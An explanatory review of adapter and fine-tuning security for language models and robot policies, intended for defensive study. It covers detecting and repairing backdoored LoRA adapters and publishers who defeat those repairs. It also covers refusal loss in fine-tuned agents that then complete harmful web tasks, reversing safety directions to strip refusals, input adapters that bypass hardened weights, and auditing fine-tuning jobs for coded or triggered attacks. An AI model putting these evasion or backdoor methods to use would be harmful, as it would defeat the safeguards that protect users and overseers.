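Weight scanning checks an adapter without running it. It measures the size of the change AB for each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much the sizes vary across the network. On the first model this also scored 1, and it caught every adapter that probing had missed. On a model with 7 billion parameters the score fell to 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The one for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged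 every clean one of rank 32. A user can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a matching threshold, but somebody must first calibrate the scan for that base model.

Finding no false alarms among so few adapters is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if all 34 had been clean, the upper limit of the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate would be

z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/(34 + 3.84) ≈ 0.10.

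Lelle notes that public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. Screening them with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would flag tens of thousands of harmless ones.

Both methods examine one adapter at a time, but users often combine several. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that are harmless individually but make a language model unsafe when combined. A site with 1,000 adapters for the same base model would have 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs to test, not counting larger groups.

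### Repairing a downloaded adapter

Some tools try to repair an adapter instead of rejecting it. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) built NeWTral, which restores a language model's refusal of harmful requests. It is a neural network that takes an adapter's weights as input and outputs corrected ones. The team trained it on pairs of adapters that had learned the same professional subject, only one of which had also learned to refuse. A user can then repair a new adapter without any training data.

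On adapters the team had made, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 70 to 13 per cent on average. Results were weaker on 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face. Across all 14, coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent, but two adapters got worse, by 4 and 6 percentage points. The rate of harmful answers fell from 63.0 to 16.0 per cent for an adapter that gave risky financial advice, and from 80.0 to 42.0 per cent for one that its publisher had designed to remove refusals. The team tested the latter on a base model it wasn't made for, so the result is weak evidence about its normal use.

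NeWTral needs a separate version for each base model, and it may need new training pairs for each kind of work. The team measured the change in weights that made an adapter safe in each of eight subjects. The average cosine between changes for different subjects was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The change that makes a medical adapter safe is therefore almost unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe, and an adapter for robot commands could well need yet another change.

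The tool also relies on the publisher not trying to defeat it. When the team acted as a publisher who had a copy of NeWTral and prepared an adapter to defeat it, the repaired model answered 85.0 per cent of harmful questions. The model answered 2.5 per cent when the adapter had no such preparation, and 82.5 per cent without any repair.

Restoring refusals would probably not have protected Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robot, because its users made harmless requests and the harm was in the command the model returned. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) targets backdoors more directly. It measures the model's internal activity on small sets of harmful and harmless requests and uses the results to build a correcting vector for each layer. Using it doesn't require knowing the hidden condition that triggers the backdoor, but does require a trustworthy base model for comparison.

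A repaired adapter may still contain its backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested several repairs that work on the weights alone. All of them suppressed the backdoor at first, but it returned within one epoch (one pass through the training data) of further training. Robot builders often train an adapter further to suit a new gripper or camera. Depending on the new data, this could revive a backdoor that was inactive in an earlier test.

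### Training only along trusted directions

Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, protects a builder who trains an adapter on data they can't fully check. Polly took 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a text model, and worked out the main directions in which their weights differ. A new adapter then has to take the form

m + c₁v₁ + … + c₁₂₈v₁₂₈,

where the starting point m and the directions v come from the existing adapters, and training adjusts only the 128 numbers c. The hope is that no setting of these numbers produces the harmful behaviour.

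On clean classification data, the restricted version of LoRA worked as well as ordinary LoRA. When Polly deliberately corrupted the labels, ordinary LoRA's accuracy fell to between 3 and 26 per cent, while the restricted version kept 62 to 96 per cent on tasks similar to those of the existing adapters. The restricted version's training error was about 120 times as high on corrupted data as on clean data, so the builder would see that something was wrong.

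Polly then tested an attacker who tailored a backdoor to the restriction. The backdoor worked 8 per cent of the time on one task, compared with 100 per cent under ordinary LoRA, but 85 per cent of the time on another. Polly tentatively suggests that the second attack worked more often because it aimed at a behaviour already common among the existing adapters. In robotics, harmful and useful actions often consist of the same movements, so a harmful robot adapter might well resemble the second attack.

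The method also relies on the existing adapters being trustworthy, which users of public adapters can't assume. Ordinary LoRA did better on tasks unlike those of the existing adapters, and controlling a new robot body might be such a task.

### Would any of this work on an input adapter or a prefix?

Lelle, Arazzi and colleagues, and Polly all tested their methods on LoRA adapters. Behavioural probing should be the easiest to transfer to robots, because the tester only has to run the adapter and watch the resulting behaviour. If the robot takes typed instructions, the test would hardly change. For a policy that uses a camera, the tester would have to vary images instead of phrases, watch the resulting movements in a simulator, and cover far more possible hidden conditions.

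Weight scanning would need a new design for prefixes and input adapters. Lelle's statistic compares changes across many matrices, but a prefix changes no matrix and the input adapter in the locomotion study had only two. NeWTral works on LoRA matrices of particular shapes, so it would have to be trained on pairs of safe and unsafe prefixes. Polly's restriction could in principle apply to prefixes for the same model, since they are lists of numbers that a builder can average and combine. It suits input adapters less well, because two small networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then produce a network that doesn't work.

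Input adapters allow one check that LoRA and prefixes don't. The output h(o) usually has the same format as the observation o, so a builder can record both and compare them. This would expose the adapter from the cart example, because every position would be off by 3. But a backdoor that rarely activates might never appear in the recordings. Capping the size of the change wouldn't be enough either, since Bai and colleagues steered simulated robot arms 88 per cent of the time under such a cap.

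In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, and found that defences for one stage seldom worked against attacks from another. They counted prefix tuning as fine-tuning but excluded attacks made purely through prompts, so it is unclear where a trained input adapter would belong.

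### What a signature would have to cover

A builder can check that a base model is genuine by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the published one. In Lelle's scenario the base weights pass this check, and the backdoor works anyway. The robot's behaviour depends on much more than the base weights. With every kind of add-on in place, the action is

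a = u(π′([w; h(p(o))])),

where π′ is the policy with any LoRA update included, w is the prefix, h is the input adapter, p is the preprocessing (such as cropping and scaling camera images), and u is the code that turns the policy's output into motor commands. A hash of the base weights covers only part of π′.

Even the hashes of the adapter files aren't enough. As Arazzi and colleagues set out, LoRA in practice includes a scaling factor, so that

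W′ = W + (α/r)AB,

and α is normally stored in a configuration file. Changing α from 16 to 64 makes the update four times as strong without altering W, A or B. The cart's offset of 3 could likewise sit in a sensor calibration file, where it would look like a routine correction.

A useful signature would have to cover the base weights, the adapter, the preprocessing and the configuration as one package, and the robot would have to verify it every time it loads the policy. Signing each part separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine genuine parts that nobody had tested together. The builder can use a signature to check who published the package and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the package is safe. A malicious supplier can sign a harmful adapter too, though the supplier then risks being traced.

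A record of origin would also connect the adapter to its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a computation without revealing the private data. The system fixes the hashes of the frozen weights in advance, and the trainer then proves that training changed only A and B and used the declared data. This could expose a supplier who lied about the training, but the proof would still be valid if the declared data included demonstrations of a harmful movement, so someone would have to inspect the data or audit the fine-tuning job. A builder who can't get that assurance might do better to train their own adapter.

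## Language-model agents that lose refusals in fine-tuning, and prefixes that restore them

A builder who trains their own adapter avoids malicious suppliers, but may still weaken a model's safety training by accident. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the weights of language models so that they would work as software agents. All the training examples were harmless, yet the models carried out more harmful requests than before fine-tuning. The team measured this behaviour directly, though only in test environments.

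### Useful tasks and harmful ones

The team trained three open models to browse the web. They also trained the same three models, plus two closed ones, to complete tasks by writing code. They tested the web agents on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite measures the share of harmless tasks an agent completes on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The team built the other benchmark, WebDojo, to test safety. Its harmful tasks include buying cocaine or hacking tools from a simulated shop, and the team counted how many the agent completed and how many it refused.

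For the coding agents, the useful tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation (MINT-ALFWorld), and the harmful tasks were risky operations on a computer (RedCode-Exec). The table gives the rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Agent | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web | 2.4 → 22.4% | 32.9 → 64.4% | 26.0 → 6.8% |
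| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Web | 5.5 → 17.0% | 20.5 → 54.8% | 4.1 → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Web | 3.0 → 7.3% | 49.3 → 60.3% | 2.7 → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 71.8 → 71.8% | 43.4 → 66.1% | 15.2 → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Code | 22.6 → 72.6% | 63.3 → 72.4% | 13.7 → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 70.2 → 85.5% | 58.3 → 86.0% | 6.0 → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1 → 70.2% | 30.1 → 42.0% | 40.1 → 37.0% |
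| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8 → 83.9% | 50.2 → 77.8% | 19.9 → 3.2% |

The paper's introduction reports that fine-tuning Llama raised its success rate by 20.0 percentage points on WebArena-Lite and by 38.09 points on WebDojo's harmful tasks. The first figure matches the table, but the second comes from an earlier version of the paper, which Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. In that version, the rate on harmful tasks rose from 23.81 to 61.90 per cent. In the final version, it rose from 32.88 to 64.38 per cent, an increase of 31.5 points.

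The percentages fit a set of 63 harmful tasks in the earlier version and 73 in the final one. Adding ten tasks can't explain all the differences, because before fine-tuning Qwen completed 9 of 63 harmful tasks in the earlier version and 36 of 73 in the final one. The team must also have changed some tasks or the scoring. As a result, the effect of fine-tuning on Qwen shrank from 43 percentage points to 11. Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning in both versions, but the size of the increase depends on how the team measured it.

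### Lost refusals or greater skill?

An agent may complete more harmful tasks because it refuses less often or because it has become better at using websites. Llama's percentages on WebDojo correspond to a rise in completed harmful tasks from 24 to 47 of 73, and a fall in refusals from 19 to 5. Even if all 14 lost refusals became completed tasks, at least nine of the 23 extra completions must come from tasks that Llama had previously attempted and failed.

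Greater skill seems to explain even more of the change in the other two web agents. GLM refused as rarely after fine-tuning as before, and Qwen refused slightly more often, yet both completed more harmful tasks. The coding results are better evidence that fine-tuning reduced refusals, because refusals fell in all five models. Llama's coding agent got no better at the useful tasks, but its refusal rate fell from 15.2 to 2.6 per cent.

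If fine-tuning has also made an agent more skilful, restoring its refusals to their old level could still leave it more dangerous than the original model. A good remedy would then have to make it refuse more often than it did before fine-tuning.

### A few words at the start of the response

Hahm and colleagues noticed that refusals usually begin the same way. On WebDojo, every refusal by the original Llama began with "I cannot". When asked to buy cocaine, the fine-tuned agent gave a probability of over 99 per cent to the symbol that begins a note about its next action. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so an agent that starts with an action will probably continue with one.

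The team first tried starting every response with "I can't" and letting the agent write the rest. Llama's web agent then refused every harmful task, but its success on useful tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent. The coding agent's success on useful tasks fell from 84.3 to 46.8 per cent, and it still completed 48.1 per cent of the harmful ones.

They therefore searched for wording that would make the agent refuse only harmful requests. Another language model, such as GPT-4o, proposed five texts in each of 20 rounds, or 100 in total. The team scored each text p on a small set of tasks that they left out of the final evaluation:

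score(p) = share of harmful tasks refused + share of useful tasks not refused.

Prefix Injection Guard (PING) uses the best texts so far as examples for the next round, provided the top score is high enough, and keeps the text with the highest score overall. One such text commits the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones.

The score counts a useful task as a success if the agent attempts it, so a prefix that made the agent worse at completing tasks would lose no points. The final evaluation did measure completed tasks, and success on useful tasks fell by an average of only 1.8 percentage points for both web and coding agents. Refusals rose by an average of 66.2 points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, to far above their original level. Some individual results were weak, however. Llama's coding agent still refused only 35.6 per cent of harmful tasks, although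 that was about three times as many as either of two separate safety filters blocked on its own.

The position of the text also mattered. With Llama's web agent, text at the start of the response produced refusals on 79.4 per cent of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3 per cent for text at the end of the user's request. The team had to put the text at the end of the request for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, because those services don't let customers write the start of a response. This still raised Gemini's refusals to 69.5 per cent, so position evidently matters less for some models.

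PING's prefix consists of ordinary words placed before the agent's answer, whereas prefix-tuning puts trained vectors before the input. Finding PING's prefix requires only running the agent and counting refusals, without computing gradients.

### Trained safety modules

Researchers have also built safety modules from vectors and weight changes. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a prefix that a developer could send customers as a security update. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained modules on documents that illustrate the AI company Anthropic's written principles, or "constitution". Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, calculated, without any training, a small weight change that strengthens refusals.

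| Module | Where the change lies | What it contains | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix patch (Arif and colleagues) | Input | 50 trained vectors | Unsafe answers fell from 68–70% to 0% on three models | Less predictable text; no count of harmless requests refused |
| Constitutional adapter (Lowet and Kurzeja) | Weights, or signals between layers | About 426,000 numbers in the LoRA version | Defence against multi-message attacks improved by about 30 points | Refusals of harmless requests rose by 10–18 points |
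| Safety direction adapter (Han and Takahashi) | Weights | One calculated direction for each layer | Safety score rose by 8.5 points on eight small models | Score for accepting harmless requests fell by 2.1 points |

The three benefits aren't comparable because the teams used different models and tests. The prefix patch's result looks the best, but its test leaves the most doubt. Arif and colleagues started with models that had become too compliant after training on harmless instructions, and trained the prefix to imitate a safer model. They then sent 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A model that refused everything would also score 0 per cent.

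The check on text quality is inconclusive. It used perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. The patched model and the safer one had identical perplexities to four decimal places on all three models. Such a match is unlikely unless the two returned the same text, perhaps a standard refusal, or somebody copied a number by mistake.

A separate patch for reducing gender bias suggests that a prefix can make a model respond too similarly to different prompts. In two printed examples, the model described a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting in almost the same words. Petrov and colleagues' analysis of prefixes, in which the same vectors pull every output in fixed directions, would predict something like this. Averaging a patch for reducing toxic language with one for reducing bias also worked badly, and the resulting model produced toxic text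 for every test prompt.

Lowet and Kurzeja measured the costs more thoroughly. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote about 18,000 documents based on the constitution and about as many based on a neutral handbook on careful work. They trained one LoRA on each set and subtracted the second from the first, to remove whatever the two had in common. The adapted weights are

W′ = W + α(A_C B_C − A_K B_K),

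where C marks the constitution, K marks the neutral handbook, and α sets the strength. A provider can raise α for a suspicious conversation and lower it again afterwards.

On a model with 4 billion parameters, the adapter defended well against attacks spread over several messages, even though none of its training documents contained a harmful request. It also worked in long conversations, where written safety instructions lost their effect. However, it made the model somewhat worse at coding and using tools, and its effects were smaller and more variable in three other model families.

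The neutral documents alone made the model easier to attack and less likely to refuse. This supports Hahm and colleagues' finding that harmless training can weaken refusals. But Han and Takahashi found no average drop in safety across four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Those models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Reversing a safety direction

The safety direction adapter relies on a simple pattern inside language models. Han and Takahashi record a model's internal activity as it reads harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. They calculate it once from a model with intact safety training and use it to adjust other models built on the same base:

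W′ = W + λv(vᵀW).

If the output of W has a component c along v, the output of W′ has the component (1 + λ)c along v. With λ = 0.2, the usual setting for the small models, this component grows by a fifth, while the part of the output perpendicular to v stays the same.

The average safety score of eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the 55.8 of the model that supplied the direction. The gain is uncertain because the three language models used as judges all agreed on only 22.4 per cent of the answers. Using one judge instead of the majority vote could turn the gain into a loss. Three of the eight models also got worse on an overall score that included general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests.

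Han and Takahashi warn that someone could steal a direction adapter and apply it in reverse to weaken refusals. They don't report testing this in their main experiments, but it is plausible because a negative λ shrinks the component that a positive λ enlarges. They also cite earlier work that weakened refusals along such directions. Hahm and colleagues tested the protective direction in agents. Adding a similar vector to the internal activity of Llama's fine-tuned web agent raised refusals on WebDojo from 0 to 95.9 per cent, but the agent also refused some harmless tasks.

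Han and Takahashi therefore propose staged disclosure. They plan to publish the evaluation tools and the code, but to release the direction adapters and the details of which layers they modify only with a review for misuse. This would keep ready-made files away from casual users but do less against a competent attacker, because the original models are public and calculating a direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. Han and Takahashi concede that nobody can make such edits impossible once a model's weights are open.

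### Who keeps the safety module in place

Researchers have also shown that trained input vectors can remove refusals from open-weight models. A prefix that removes refusals can have the same size and format as one that strengthens them, so an inspector would have to run the model to tell them apart. The dual use that Przystupa and colleagues suspected in control policies is therefore well established for language models.

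Like the networks that clean a robot's observations, a safety module protects only while the person running the model keeps it. Arif and colleagues count it as an advantage that customers can remove their patch without changing the base model, but a harmful deployer can do so just as easily. To remove PING, a deployer only has to delete one piece of text from the agent's software.

A harmful deployer may not need to attack an agent's refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning for browsing or coding can weaken them while making the agent more capable. Searching the training data for harmful examples would turn up none. This can happen even when the deployer rents a closed model. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding tasks, its refusal rate fell from 19.9 to 3.2 per cent.

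These modules are most useful when an honest company runs the agent and the danger comes from users, who can't delete the modules. Lowet and Kurzeja designed their adapter for this situation and did not test it against attackers who have the weights. A builder who downloads a stranger's adapter could also add one of these modules, but the doubts about tools for repairing such adapters apply here too.

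All these methods depend on the model having learned to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Even when Hahm and colleagues' agents obeyed, their internal activity still marked phrases such as "hacking tools" as harmful, so PING could use that recognition to restore refusals. Most motor-control policies have never learned to refuse. The locomotion policies in Przystupa and colleagues' study, for example, receive no requests to refuse.

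A vision-language-action model receives written instructions, and a developer could train it to stay still when an instruction is harmful. But a harmless instruction can lead to a harmful movement, so the model would have to assess the scene and the planned movement as well as the words. None of these experiments tested that kind of assessment.

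## Hardened models, fine-tuning audits and release rules against a harmful deployer

A harmful deployer can delete a safety module, so some researchers have tried to build protection into the model's weights. They want the model to do its intended work well but be slow or expensive to adapt for harm. Others have looked to the company that hosts the model, or to tests and rules that apply before release. Almost all of this work concerns language models and attacks that change their weights. It measures harmful answers directly, but any conclusions about robot policies are inferences.

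### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted an attacker to gain nothing by starting from a pretrained model. They measured the attacker's advantage as

E(θ) = (best harmful score starting from θ) − (best harmful score starting from random weights),

where the attacker has the same examples and the same number of attempts in both cases. If E is zero or less, the attacker might as well train a new model.

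Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), takes a pretrained model and trains it further on two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current weights θ on the harmful task for K steps, which produces the weights θ₁, …, θ_K. On the outer level, training adjusts θ to reduce

L_useful(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ),

where L is the model's error on a task. The first term keeps the model good at its useful task. Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards weights from which the attacker still makes many errors after fine-tuning. The simulated attacker improves during training too, so the model doesn't just learn to resist a weak opponent.

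The team tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The useful task was to identify the person's profession, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn from ten examples to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy.

After 50,000 steps of MLAC, the attacker got 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings, and the team repeated this search six times with different data. The attacker did about as well as if it had started from random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the real attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method that removes information about gender from the model without simulating fine-tuning had no visible effect. The model trained with MLAC also learned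 to recognise professions from a few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, but this comparison favours MLAC because its training included that task.

The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. For a robot, the two terms of the objective may also conflict, for instance if the harmful and useful tasks both require a steady grip. Profession and gender are much easier to separate than two such tasks.

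Henderson and colleagues considered an attacker who could change the weights and choose which layers to freeze. They left prefixes and adapter layers to future work.

### How long the resistance lasts

Teams that develop defences against harmful fine-tuning often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that independent teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

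*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. The researchers used nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models, including five versions that other teams had hardened. Eight of the attacks changed the weights, through full fine-tuning or LoRA, and two of these used only harmless data. The ninth trained a soft prompt. For most attacks, the researchers tried 40 settings on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

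They imposed that limit because a damaged model can look dangerous without being useful to anyone. Without the limit, the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, complied with harmful requests but scored only 18 per cent on the knowledge test, down from 59. This is like disrupting a robot when the aim was to redirect it.

The harmfulness score ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most resistant hardened version used TAR, which also simulates attacks during training. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the hardened model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but regrading them raised the score only to 0.24.

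Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without ruining the model. Some helped against a weaker attacker. Booster, a defence designed to make each step of harmful training less effective, lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 steps and mostly harmless data. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR in the same comparison still scored at least 0.82. Hardening may therefore protect against careless or half-hearted fine-tuning, but a deployer who owns the weights can keep training.

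The soft prompt is the closest of the nine attacks to the methods in Przystupa and colleagues' warning. It raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but this may partly be because the team did not search for better settings. They used one published setting because each run required seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack.

### Does removing knowledge help?

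A developer could instead keep the harmful material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier teams had tested. Casper and colleagues say this resistance lasted for thousands of steps. They add that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

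Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute what that resistance means. They start from the fact that two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function and still learn at different speeds. A toy model with two weights shows why:

y = uvx.

With u = v = 1, the output equals x. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, it also equals x. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product uv in proportion to

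u² + v²,

which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. The second model learns about fifty times as fast, at least at the start, although nobody could tell the two apart from their answers.

The weights of larger networks can also be rescaled without changing the networks' answers. The team rescaled two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They then fine-tuned both models on questions about hazardous biology for 293 steps.

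| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling alone made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. After rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 225 steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the training questions, up from 125. The filtered model needed 150 without rescaling.

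Rosati and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that the reported resistance was just an artefact of how the weights represented the model. On new questions, which are a better test of what a model has learned, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 percentage points below the unfiltered one. With only three runs of each, that gap could be chance, but the runs can't rule out a real difference either. The attack was also short, at 293 steps, compared with the thousands that Casper and colleagues mention. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that the number of steps an attack takes is an unreliable measure of what a model doesn't know.

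They also prove a general limit. Suppose that a developer wants to guarantee a minimum number of steps based only on how much harmful information the weights contain. Rescaling doesn't alter the amount of information, so the guarantee has to hold for every rescaled version, including the one that learns fastest:

guaranteed steps ≤ steps needed by the fastest version.

The team constructs a model that contains no information about the harmful task, by their measure, and still learns it in one step.

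### Why an input adapter may bypass hardening

Rescaling the policy's weights without changing the function they compute makes no difference to an input adapter. To train the adapter h, an attacker needs to know how the policy's output changes with its input. This is the same for any two sets of weights that compute the same function, so h learns equally fast with either. Rosati and colleagues note that rescaling frozen weights leaves the gradient for the trained part unchanged. Rescaling also makes no difference to a prefix at the input layer, but it does affect LoRA.

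Making a policy's weights hard to retrain, without changing what the policy does, gives no protection against an attacker who leaves those weights alone. MLAC changes what the model computes, so it might offer some protection. To find out, a developer would have to include input adapters and prefixes among the attacks simulated in training, then test the model against others that were not included.

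Removing an ability from the policy is more promising, because a frozen policy can't produce actions that no input elicits. However, the input can supply some of what is missing. Casper and colleagues report that a language model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when its input contained the answers. A robot policy that has never seen a weapon might likewise handle one competently if an adapter made it look like a familiar tool, though nobody in these studies tested that.

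### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model and runs the result on its own servers. A harmful deployer can use such a service too, but the company can inspect the job before it lets anyone use the adapted model.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, do this inspection. The auditing agent can read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It can also write code and run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapting their wording to suspicious patterns in the data. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10.

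The team tested it on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which changes the weights. Eight were attacks from earlier research:

- Two trained the model on harmless-looking examples that prepared it to obey under a particular instruction.
- Two taught the model to exchange harmful messages in code.
- One hid a little harmful data in a large harmless dataset.
- Two trained the model to write insecure software, which can make it misbehave more widely. In one of these, the misbehaviour depended on a hidden condition.
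- One used only lists of numbers produced by a misaligned model.

A filter that checked each training example separately would have passed all eight. The other five models were trained on ordinary data, including general instructions, questions about proteins and text in Kashmiri.

The agent audited each model 20 times. With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, it detected 56.2 per cent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It detected every kind of attack at least once, and attacks using lists of numbers were the hardest to detect. In the coded attacks, it could learn the code from the training examples and then use it to question the model.

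The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is the weakest part of this result. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of ordinary models. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, and even that is too narrow because the audits covered only five models. When the team allowed no false alarms, detection with the same tools fell from 56.2 per cent (90 of 160 audits) to 6.2 per cent (10 of 160).

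Other arrangements were steadier. An agent with fewer tools detected 45.3 per cent of attacks without a false alarm. Another version, in which a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score, detected 49.4 per cent, also without a false alarm. It used only the training data and questions to the models.

Even a true rate of 1 per cent could overwhelm a company if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about

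0.01 × 99,900 ≈ 999

false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The company could use the audit to choose jobs for human review, but it could hardly ban every customer who set off an alarm.

Some false alarms occurred because the auditor noticed weakened refusals in models that the experiment counted as benign. Harmless fine-tuning can have this effect, as Hahm and colleagues found with software agents. A company that cares about harmful behaviour, whatever the customer intended, might want to know about those cases. But a capable auditor can also talk an ordinary model into misbehaving, which tells the company little about the customer.

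An agent auditing a robot policy would have to interpret demonstrations made of video and motor commands, and then watch the adapted policy in a simulator, so a list of forbidden requests would not be enough.

### Restraining the training itself

A host can also limit what a job teaches the model while training is still under way. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained language models to minimise

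L = (1 − β)L_task + βL_drift,

where L_task measures how badly the model reproduces the customer's examples and L_drift measures how far its answers have moved from those of a safe reference model. The weight β depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)s.

β is small when the examples look harmless, so the model learns freely, and grows when they look dangerous, which holds the model close to the reference. The risk score can come from another language model that scores the answers, or from a small classifier based on the model's internal activity before it answers.

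The team tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 96 to 97 per cent of harmful requests. With the adaptive method, they complied with between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent, close to their rates before fine-tuning. Three other defences left the rate between 59 and 89 per cent.

However, a simpler method of constrained fine-tuning did nearly as well, with rates between 4.3 and 14.0 per cent. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from constraining the model at all, and less from adjusting the constraint to the risk. A dataset of only harmful examples is also easier to defend against than a mixed one, because the model loses nothing useful by failing to learn from it. Goel and colleagues also tested mixed datasets and report that the models remained competitive on ordinary tasks.

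The method would be difficult to apply to motor control. It relies on a safe reference model that already refuses harmful requests, and on internal signals of harmful intent. A robot policy that has never learned to refuse provides neither. Keeping the adapted policy close to the original would also prevent the robot from learning to control a new body or do a new job, which is usually why the customer wants to adapt the policy.

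### Why these defences need a host

Both methods work only if the defender runs the adaptation. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them without submitting anything for audit. They can also set β to zero or use training software that has no such term. Hossain and colleagues excluded such defences from their tests of open models for the same reason.

A host sees only the adaptation that happens on its own servers. A customer who trains an input adapter on an open copy of the policy never submits a fine-tuning job, so the host has no dataset to inspect and can only monitor queries. A customer who uses a prefix with the hosted model must at least send the host the trained vectors, which the host can audit.

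Developers can keep some control without running the whole model themselves. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the user runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Each exchange with the server adds a delay, which is a serious drawback for a robot that has to keep its balance, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues also discuss locking a model to approved hardware, which requires specialised machines. Both methods make the weights harder to retrain, but a user can still alter the observations the model receives.

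### Testing a model as an attacker would adapt it

Nobody can recall open weights, so a developer has to estimate before release what others could turn the model into. *The “Bubble” of Risk* argues that testing only the original model understates the risk. Wei and his colleagues at Princeton tested software agents on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They spent less than $36 on eight hours of computing with an H100, a data-centre processor, and improved an agent's success rate by more than 40 per cent over the baseline.

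Only one of their five methods changed the model's weights. The method with the greatest potential revised the agent's written prompt after each failure. A test limited to fine-tuning would therefore have missed the largest risk they found.

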